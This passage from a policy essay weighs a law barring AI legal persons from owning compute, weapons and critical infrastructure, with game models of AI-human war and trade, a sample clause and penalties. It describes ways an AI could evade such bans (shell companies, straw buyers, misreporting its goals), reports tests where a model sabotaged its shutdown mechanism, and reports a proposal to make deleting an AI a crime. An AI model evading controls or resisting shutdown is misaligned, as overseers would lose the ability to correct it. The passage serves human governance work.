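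But the value of attacking may not stay at 10. If the AI could buy compute freely and each round's purchases added 2 to the value of an attack, attacking would be worth 18 after four rounds, more than the 16 from continued trade. A ban on buying compute, with a cap on renting it, could keep the peace for longer if it prevented that growth and preserved most of the gain from trade.

A weapons ban has a drawback too. In another of the article's examples, a war would destroy 20 percent of all resources and each side would have an even chance of winning the rest, so fighting would be worth 40 percent of the original resources to each. If a weapons ban cut the AI's chance of winning to a quarter, fighting would be worth 20 percent to the AI and 60 percent to humans. The AI would accept a smaller share to avoid war, but it would also have more reason to fear that humans would attack, and in a stag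 hunt that fear can lead it to attack.

### Scarce compute and human labour

A compute ban might help cooperation in one way, by keeping human labour valuable. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI whose only goal is to find prime numbers. It is better than humans at repairing servers, but any compute it uses to steer a repair robot is compute it can't use to find primes. It may therefore hire a human in exchange for something it can easily provide, such as a vaccine formula. The human is worse at the job but gives up less by doing it, which is known as comparative advantage.

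An AI's incentive to cooperate with humans depends on which resource it is short of. If it is short of energy, it has a reason to take the energy that keeps humans alive. Humans don't need AI chips to survive, so an AI that is short of chips can gain by keeping humans around.

A cap on compute would keep chips scarce for the AI. Suppose a repair takes 10 accelerator-hours of robot control, and a human would do it for $100. If the AI can get more compute at $2.50 an hour, it does the repair itself for $25. If a cap makes each hour worth $20 to the AI in other work, doing the repair itself would mean giving up $200 of that work, so it hires the human.

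How much an AI loses overall depends on its goals. An AI that wants to find prime numbers has little use for money it cannot turn into compute, whereas one that wants to restore forests can buy land and seedlings. A regulator would struggle to base a compute cap on an AI's goals, because an AI that wanted more chips would have a reason to misreport its goals.

### Owning compute, or losing it as a punishment

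Some proposals would give AI systems far more secure access to compute than the ban allows. In *Against Coercion*, the philosopher Sekatskaya (2026) argues that the main reason for an AI takeover would be humans' ability to switch AI off. She would make deleting an AI a crime and give each AI ownership of its weights and the compute it needs to exist, a right as inalienable as a human's right to bodily integrity. AI systems would pay taxes and bear legal liability, and humans would supply energy and microchips.

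This conflicts with a complete ban on acquiring compute, but a capped ban might need little adjustment. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a one-terabyte model needs at least eight of them to hold its weights. A holding cap of 100,000 TPP would allow only six, so the cap would have to rise to about 127,000 to allow eight.

Copies are a bigger problem, because if a thousand copies of the model each had this right, they could together claim 8,000 accelerators. Sekatskaya leaves open how to count AI systems that can multiply. Salib and Goldstein would deny them a right to reproduce, because unsupervised copying could quickly leave humans outnumbered.

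Salib and Goldstein also doubt that a right not to be deleted would keep the peace on its own. In one version of their model, humans earn 5,000 by attacking a passive AI. Humans could instead exploit it less harshly, keeping 3,500 and leaving it 1,500, and neither side would do better by changing strategy. But if the attack earns only 3,999, no division is stable, because the AI needs more than 1,000 to stay peaceful and humans need more than 3,000 to prefer exploiting it to leaving it alone. Sekatskaya's contract is less fragile because it also includes economic cooperation, which can benefit both sides.

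AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) opposes the laws against AI personhood enacted in Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee. It suggests that a judge might cut lawbreaking AI persons off from compute, which assumes that law-abiding ones have access to it. A blanket ban would weaken this threat, because AIs that obeyed the law would be denied compute too.

A court can cut an AI's compute as punishment only after the AI has broken the law, and cutting off all of it could provoke the same resistance as a blocking order. A judge could impose smaller penalties, such as taking away a tenth of the system's rented hours for a month. But AI Frontiers accepts that nobody yet knows when legal incentives would influence an AI's behaviour.

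### Suspension instead of deletion

In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Alexander and Simon (2026) respond to critics such as the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio and the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who worry that AI rights would make it harder to shut down a dangerous system. They distinguish a kill switch, which destroys the system, from an off-switch, which suspends it and stores its weights and current state. American law already restricts some people's liberty in order to protect others, as with quarantine and pre-trial detention. They argue that the law could likewise require an off-switch even for AI systems with a fundamental right to continue existing.

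Humans could offer an AI continued existence without letting it own any compute by suspending it and storing its weights. Storing a one-terabyte file costs very little compared with running it. Suspension could still seriously set back the AI's goals if they had deadlines, so it might fear a suspension with no review date almost as much as deletion.

Company status is closer to what Salib and Goldstein propose for AI systems. Alexander and Simon think the problem is already solved for AI systems with that status, because a state can dissolve the companies it creates. This power seems insufficient, because dissolving a company ends its legal existence but someone still has to find the servers and stop the program. An AI that expected the state to dissolve it at will would also have less reason to save and trade.

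### Whether trade would restrain a powerful AI

Salib and Goldstein concede that trade would not restrain an AI that could win a war with almost no losses. Sekatskaya discusses a related scenario from the AI safety literature, in which a superintelligence replaces human civilisation with a digital copy so that it can still get whatever it needs from people. She replies that the copy would take a lot of resources and be unreliable, and that a war could disrupt the factories and power supplies the AI depends on. She accepts that robots may eventually be able to run the factories, which would weaken her point about them.

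Evidence from human conflicts somewhat supports the trade argument. Salib and Goldstein cite research that found less religious violence in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had historically traded. In a randomised experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But none of these groups could copy themselves or do without human labour, so the findings are weak evidence about AI.

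If trade would not restrain an AI, a compute ban does not harm cooperation, and any delay it causes is useful. The ban's effect on incentives is a serious objection only for AIs strong enough to threaten humans but that still have something to gain from them.

### Renting as a compromise

The law could bar AI legal persons from owning large amounts of compute but give them a secure right to rent it. A provider could end a lease early only for reasons stated in the contract or on a regulator's order. It would then have to store the AI's weights and state and refund any unused payment. The AI could ask a court to review the decision.

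Salib and Goldstein's model fits rented compute better than owned compute. The model fixes an attacker's total payoff, so an AI that attacks forfeits whatever it earned from earlier trades. That is realistic for rented compute, which a provider can cut off, but an AI that owned its chips might keep them. If it attacked after two rounds of trade and kept its gains, it would have 8 from trade and 10 from the attack, for a total of 18, compared with 12 from three rounds of peaceful trade.

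An AI's trust in a lease would depend partly on who profits from it. At $2.50 an hour, an accelerator rented out continuously for five years earns $109,500 and costs $71,900 to buy and run. The provider therefore has a reason to honor the lease, although a weaker one if other customers are waiting for the same chips. The government is more likely than the provider to order the AI's compute cut off, and would lose much less if that happened.

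The American government changed its policy on H20 chip sales to China within months, so an AI might expect its own access to compute to change as quickly. More reassuringly, Salib and Goldstein point out that foreign companies and immigrants often have secure contract and property rights without a vote. Few governments tax them so heavily that these rights become worthless, because the country would lose the benefits of their business.

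The AI's trust that it will keep its access matters most for the compute it runs on. Suppose it gains 3.3 a round from trade, discounts future gains as before, and sees a 20 percent chance each round of permanently losing its rented compute. If it rents only spare capacity, a cut-off reduces its gain by 1.3 a round, and trade is still worth about 11, more than an attack. If a cut-off would stop it from running, trade is worth only about 8.

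This is an argument for letting an AI own enough compute to run one copy of itself and rent any more it needs. But that copy is the one humans would most need to stop in an emergency. It would be safer for humans to control all the hardware and for several independent custodians to store the weights, so that no single company could destroy the AI by deleting a file. But each additional custodian would be another place from which someone could steal the weights.

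Salib and Goldstein favour granting rights before AI systems become dangerous, because humans could still dominate them then and would be giving something up by trading fairly. Humans could start with short leases to weak systems, which would require them to give up little, and more capable systems could later check whether courts had enforced those leases. A few arbitrary seizures could undo the trust built by that record. The article quotes a history of Portugal that describes how the Inquisition took all the assets of its victims, many of them wealthy merchants. Foreign merchants could not recover what they had lent to those in prison, and became reluctant to do business with the Portuguese.

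## A sample ban tested on seven transactions

A legislature could assemble most of a ban on AI legal persons acquiring compute, weapons and critical infrastructure from laws that already exist.

| Law | Whom it bars | Assets | Verb | Threshold | Who checks | Penalty | Common leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firearms | Felons and eight other classes | Guns, ammunition | Possess, receive | Any amount | Licensed dealers | Up to 15 years in prison | Straw buyers |
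| Broadcasting | Foreigners | Broadcast licences | Hold, own | 20% directly, 25% through a parent | FCC | No licence | Waivers |
| Reactors | Foreigners | Reactor licences | Own, control, dominate | No percentage | NRC | No licence | Exemptions for allies |
| Airlines | Non-citizens | Airline licences | Own, control | Over 25% of votes | Transportation Department | No licence | Loans and vetoes |
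| CFIUS | Nobody in advance | Businesses, some land | Control, gain access | Case by case | CFIUS | Fines, forced sale | Deals nobody files |
| Sanctions | Listed persons | All property | Have any interest | 50% combined | Banks, sellers | Fines, prison if wilful | Relatives, 49% stakes |
| Chip export controls | Buyers in certain countries | Advanced chips | Export, supply | TPP and density | Exporters | Fines, prison | Smuggling, rental |
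| Pathogens | Restricted persons | Listed germs and toxins | Possess, ship, receive | Any listed agent | Laboratories, FBI | Up to 10 years in prison | Split DNA orders |

How people can get around a ban depends largely on which act it forbids. If a law forbids only owning guns, a felon can leave his with his brother and still direct their use. A Chinese company can get around a law that forbids only exporting chips by renting the same chips in Indonesia.

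### The clause

The following text is an illustration, not a bill or anyone's proposal.

> 1. An AI legal person may not own, possess or control a barred asset without a licence.
> 2. The barred assets are:
>    - (a) firearms, everything on the Munitions List, and drones that carry or can release a weapon, none of which can be licensed;
>    - (b) accelerators with a combined TPP above 100,000, counting AI legal persons that run the same model as one holder unless they prove that they act independently;
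>    - (c) systems on the critical infrastructure list.
> 3. A person controls an asset if they have the power to decide what it does, or to send it commands that take effect without a human's approval, whether through shares, a loan, a contract, an employee or any other means. A customer that rents accelerators within the legal rental limits does not control them.
> 4. A company counts as an AI legal person if AI legal persons together hold at least 25 percent of its equity or votes, or control it.
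> 5. A transfer or contract that breaks this clause has no legal effect. If a creditor may not hold a barred asset, the asset is sold to an independent buyer and the creditor receives the money.
> 6. A supplier may not deliver a barred asset until it has verified who will control it.

"Possess" comes from firearms law. It keeps the ban in force after the sale, so a human-owned company could not buy accelerators and then hand them over.

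The phrase "any other means" comes from the U.S. Code's test of whether Americans own a shipping company. The test requires a majority of the company's shares to be free of any trust in a foreigner's favour. It also bars any "contract or understanding" that lets a foreigner direct most of the votes, and any other means of giving a foreigner control.

The clause defines control because an undefined term can change meaning without a vote. U.S. law requires airlines to be under the "actual control" of citizens. In *Actual Control of U.S. Air Carriers* (2006), the U.S. Department of Transportation proposed to refine its interpretation of those words without changing the statute.

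The rule on copies responds to a problem raised in *How to Count AIs* (2026), which imagines identical twins named Anna and Betty. If the twins care only that one of them succeeds, punishing Anna achieves nothing while Betty is free to carry on. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna for what Betty did will not deter Betty. Officials therefore need to know which AI systems share goals, but they cannot see goals. Paragraph 2(b) presumes that copies act together unless they prove otherwise. This could be a heavy burden on harmless systems. For example, a thousand bookkeeping firms running one popular model would have to prove their independence or share an allowance of six H200s.

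Paragraph 5 stops ownership from passing, which avoids the claim Ralls had as an owner. Paragraph 6 copies the Affiliates Rule, under which an exporter that cannot establish a customer's ownership has to wait.

Software could make some of these checks. *How to Count AIs* proposes "A-corps", companies through which AI systems would hold property and act using cryptographic keys. The main keyholder could give a helper system a token that allows purchases up to $100, and a bank would check the token before paying. A register could similarly mark every AI legal person's key as invalid for barred assets, so that a chip seller's website would immediately refuse an order made with one. This check would miss an AI system that paid with a human's credit card, because the system would never show its key.

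### Buying and renting 1,000 accelerators

An AI legal person that orders 1,000 H200s breaks paragraph 1 by trying to "own" chips with a combined TPP of about 15.8 million, 158 times the limit. The seller would have to refuse delivery, and if the sale went through anyway, it would not transfer ownership.

If the buyer wanted the accelerators for drug research, it would have to get a licence or rent them instead. At the rental and purchase prices used earlier, renting an accelerator continuously for five years costs $37,600 more than owning it, so the ban would cost this buyer up to $37.6 million.

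Renting the same 1,000 H200s for 90 days costs $5.4 million and could provide about 3.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> training operations, ten times what GPT-3 took. The renter decides what the chips do, so it counts as controlling them unless it stays within the rental limits. If Congress borrowed the 12 million TPP limit from the November export rule, the AI legal person could rent only 757 H200s at once, but it could still do the same work in 119 days. A limit on simultaneous use would therefore do little more than delay the work by 29 days, so the clause also needs a yearly limit on hours.

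### Holding 24 percent of a data-centre company

Paragraph 4 allows this 24 percent stake as long as the holder does not control the company and other AI legal persons own less than 1 percent. But a stake of that size can be enough for control. If the AI legal person votes at a meeting where only 45 percent of the company's votes are cast, it casts 53 percent of them. The words "or control it" would then apply, but a regulator would have to study attendance at past meetings to find out.

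The investor's rights can also grow while its stake stays the same. The Federal Register's *Provisions Pertaining to Certain Transactions by Foreign Persons Involving Real Estate* (2020) notes that CFIUS can review new investments and some changes in a foreign investor's rights. A regulator of AI investors would need the same power in case, for example, a 24 percent shareholder later gained a veto over new customers.

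A fixed threshold can also bring a company under the ban even if the AI legal person buys no shares. Suppose the company has 100 million shares, of which the AI legal person owns 24 million. If the company buys back and cancels 5 million shares from other investors, the AI's stake rises to 25.3 percent. The company now counts as an AI legal person and may not keep its own accelerators.

Human shareholders would bear most of the cost. A better rule would suspend the AI's votes immediately and give it, say, 90 days to sell the excess shares. The company would lose its hardware only if the AI still controlled the company after that.

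### Lending against the chips, then foreclosing

A secured loan gives the lender a claim on particular property if the borrower does not repay. In American states, the lender can generally take the property after a default and sell it or, if the borrower does not object, keep it in place of the debt. An AI legal person could therefore lend to a struggling data-centre company, with the company's chips as security, in the hope of acquiring them.

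Under the CFIUS rule for foreign lenders, which FindLaw reproduces, a loan does not by itself count as a covered transaction, even if it is secured on the borrower's assets. CFIUS accepts a filing when a default or similar event creates a significant possibility that the lender will gain control. In a real estate example in FindLaw's *Lending transactions*, CFIUS would review a default that passed a building to a foreign lender. CFIUS treats a loan differently if it comes with rights typical of a shareholder. In one example, it treats a foreign bank's loan to a sensitive business as an investment because the bank receives dividends and one of fifteen board seats.

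The sample clause would allow the loan. It would probably also allow a promise not to sell the chips without the lender's consent, because that promise does not let the lender decide how the chips are used. A right to choose the data centre's customers, however, would give the lender control "through a loan".

If the borrower defaulted, the ban on possession would stop the AI legal person from taking the chips. It would receive only money under paragraph 5, and a human receiver would have to sell the chips. If the borrower owed $24 million and the sale raised $20 million, the AI would lose $4 million. A human-owned lender could instead keep the chips and rent them out until prices recovered. AI lenders would probably charge more interest to cover this risk.

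One way to reduce the cost would be to adapt the CFIUS rule, which exempts foreign banks in some lending groups if they cannot act against the borrower without the consent of most of the American lenders. An AI legal person could likewise join a group of lenders whose human-owned members decided what happened after a default, but it should still receive only money.

### A drone and a laboratory robot

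If an employee buys an armed drone on an AI legal person's orders, the AI controls it "through an employee", whoever's name is on the receipt. Banning this purchase costs almost nothing in lost business. The employee would also need to face punishment, as under the firearms rule on people who work for prohibited persons, which carries up to ten years in prison according to the U.S. Code's *Penalties*. That rule applies to individuals while they are "being employed", so a freelance buyer might argue that it does not apply to him. The ban's phrase "any other means" stops the AI from avoiding the ban by using a freelancer, and the penalty for buyers should cover freelancers too.

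Camera drones for inspecting pipelines are not barred assets, even if an AI buys 500 of them. But a mechanic could later fit each one with a device for dropping grenades. The AI would then hold barred weapons, though the supplier would have done nothing wrong and officials might not find out. The clause therefore needs to require a licence for ordinary drones above a set number.

The clause does not cover automated laboratory equipment. A robot that moves liquids between test tubes can help develop a vaccine or a pathogen, so barring AI legal persons from acquiring one would block the kind of trade that Salib and Goldstein want to encourage. Barring them from holding the dangerous germs and toxins would block less of that trade, and Congress could do this by amending the pathogen statute.

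DNA synthesisers deserve separate treatment because a buyer with its own machine has less need to order DNA from companies that check their customers' orders. Requiring a licence for these machines would affect far fewer purchases than requiring one for all laboratory robots. The robot's built-in computer would count towards the compute limit, but a chip as powerful as an RTX 4080 would use only about 3 percent of that limit.

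### Running a waterworks

An AI legal person that contracts to run a water utility's control system would own neither the pipes nor the computers. The ban's words "send it commands" would still prohibit the contract if the system serves at least 10,000 people and the AI can open valves without a human's approval. They would also cover an AI contractor that installs software updates without approval, because an update can change what the valves do later. The AI could still legally give advice or send commands that a human approves one by one.

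The clause would not apply in a town of 9,000, or in fifty such towns that hired the same AI, unless the list went by the total number of people one operator supplies.

Paragraph 5 could also leave the town with nobody to run its pumps that night if a court finds that the contract has no legal effect. Unlike a sale of chips, which can be voided at once, an operating contract has to end in stages. The regulator should be able to appoint a temporary human operator and keep the AI available for questions, without letting it send commands.

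### Fines for power gained

Salib and Goldstein would base an AI's penalty on how much power it gained from the breach, not on the harm done so far. Such a penalty might look severe for a human who did the same thing, but they argue that harsh penalties burden a very competent actor less, because it can comply easily.

This is the right aim, but it is difficult to measure. The same 1,000 chips could train a bookkeeping model or a dangerous successor, and officials would need to reconstruct what happened inside the data centre to know which. The asset ban is attractive because it avoids the need for this. A fine could instead depend on how much hardware the AI held and for how long, with a higher rate for larger holdings.

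Suppose the rate is $5 an hour for each of the first 100 accelerators above the limit and $50 an hour for each one after that. An AI legal person that secretly held 1,000 H200s for 90 days would be 994 over the limit and owe about $98 million, eighteen times the rental price. One that was only 100 over would owe $1.1 million. The fine rises much faster than the number of chips, which makes sense if small quantities add little danger.

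An AI that went over the 25 percent limit because of a share buyback gained power by accident, so it should owe nothing if it sold the excess on time.

### Splitting into small companies

A fine works only if the offender can pay it. Suppose an AI legal person with $50 million divides it among 100 companies with $500,000 each, and one of them buys the chips on credit. If a court fines that company $98 million, the government collects $500,000. It can't collect the other $49.5 million because limited liability protects a company's owners from its debts.

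Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank studies this problem in a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026). He argues that AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so a minimum capital requirement for each one loses its effect. Owners keep most of their protection from liability even if they put a few units of the activity in each entity instead of one. He would add up liability across all entities under common control, so in the example the other 99 companies would also have to pay.

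*How to Count AIs* is more optimistic, expecting registration fees and capital requirements to discourage splitting. It argues that splitting would also make an AI's own work harder, and points out that AT&T has not created millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers. But an AI does not need millions of companies. If registration costs $1,000, a hundred companies cost $100,000, which is a good investment if it protects $49.5 million. Zucca's remedy is therefore safer for a compute ban. Courts can already make owners pay when they underfund a company or mix its money with their own, but only case by case and after the harm.

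Zucca's second concern is that many AI entities run on the same model, so one defect can make them all cause harm at once. Suppose the harm is $1 billion and the entities can pay only $100 million. He argues that the developer should bear nearly all of the remaining $900 million, and the full harm if nobody can observe its safety work. By comparison, banks that package loans for sale sometimes have to keep 5 percent of the risk, which would be only $45 million of the $900 million.

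Capital rules may not help with rare disasters either. Insurance regulation uses a 99.5 percent standard, which roughly means holding enough capital to survive 199 years out of 200. If a shared defect would cause a disaster once in 500 years, a company could meet the standard without holding any capital for that disaster, so preventing it would not reduce the capital the company must hold.

### Four penalties compared

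*Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (Brensing, 2026) describes "responsibility gaps", where existing law cannot satisfactorily attribute an AI's action to its developer, operator or user. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) suggests creating a legal "individual" that can be sanctioned when an AI makes contracts. Four sanctions are plausible for the sample clause.

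**Forfeiture** takes away the asset. Under the U.S. Code, the government may seize only guns that it has individually identified as part of an offence. A similar rule would suit chips with serial numbers, but the AI would keep whatever it had trained on them. For straw purchasing and gun trafficking, the offender also forfeits property derived from the proceeds, directly or indirectly. Similar wording could cover a model trained on illegal hardware, although officials might not find every copy.

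Forfeiture also has to apply to dishonest sellers. Under paragraph 5, the seller still owns the chips after an illegal sale, so without a further rule the seller might keep both the chips and the payment.

Taking away all of the AI's contracting rights would leave it with nothing to gain from obeying the law, and would also hurt its unpaid employees and customers. A narrower penalty would bar it from lending to or investing in data-centre companies for five years. The bar would have to cover every company under the same control, or the AI could quickly register a new one to get around it.

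**Suspension of compute** would affect almost any AI, which also makes it the most dangerous of the four. *How to Count AIs* describes tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted did so more often when told that the machine held their only copy and they would never run again. The tests used artificial situations and now-old models, but they suggest that a court should keep the weights safe and set an end date for any suspension. A small cut in rented hours would be a safer start.

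**Liability for human counterparties** can stop a breach before delivery. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) warns that AI personhood could let people hide behind "synthetic fronts". Liability also answers this concern, because a human who used an AI legal person as a disposable buyer would be liable for the purchase.

The gun-trafficking law allows a fine of up to twice the gross profits or other proceeds, and how well the fine deters depends on which of these a court uses. Suppose a seller makes $5 million profit on a $50 million sale and has a one in ten chance of being caught. If the fine is twice the profit, the expected fine is $1 million, which is less than the seller gains. If it is twice the sale price, the expected fine is $10 million. Prison would still be necessary to deter a straw buyer, who might earn a $1 million fee and have no other money to lose.

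The sample clause needs forfeiture and counterparty liability most, because neither requires officials to predict how an AI will react to a threat. Fines on the AI are useful if they reach its whole group of companies. A seventh paragraph could read:

> 7. The government may take any asset held in breach of this clause, the payment for it, and any model trained on it. The AI legal person and all companies under the same control owe a fine that rises with the size and duration of the breach. Anyone who knowingly helps may go to prison and owes up to twice the price of the asset. For repeated breaches, a court may reduce the AI legal person's rented compute for a fixed period.

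The word "knowingly" protects the technician whom an AI deceived, but it also protects a supplier that asked no questions. A supplier that skipped the check in paragraph 6 should therefore pay a fine whether or not it knew who the buyer was.
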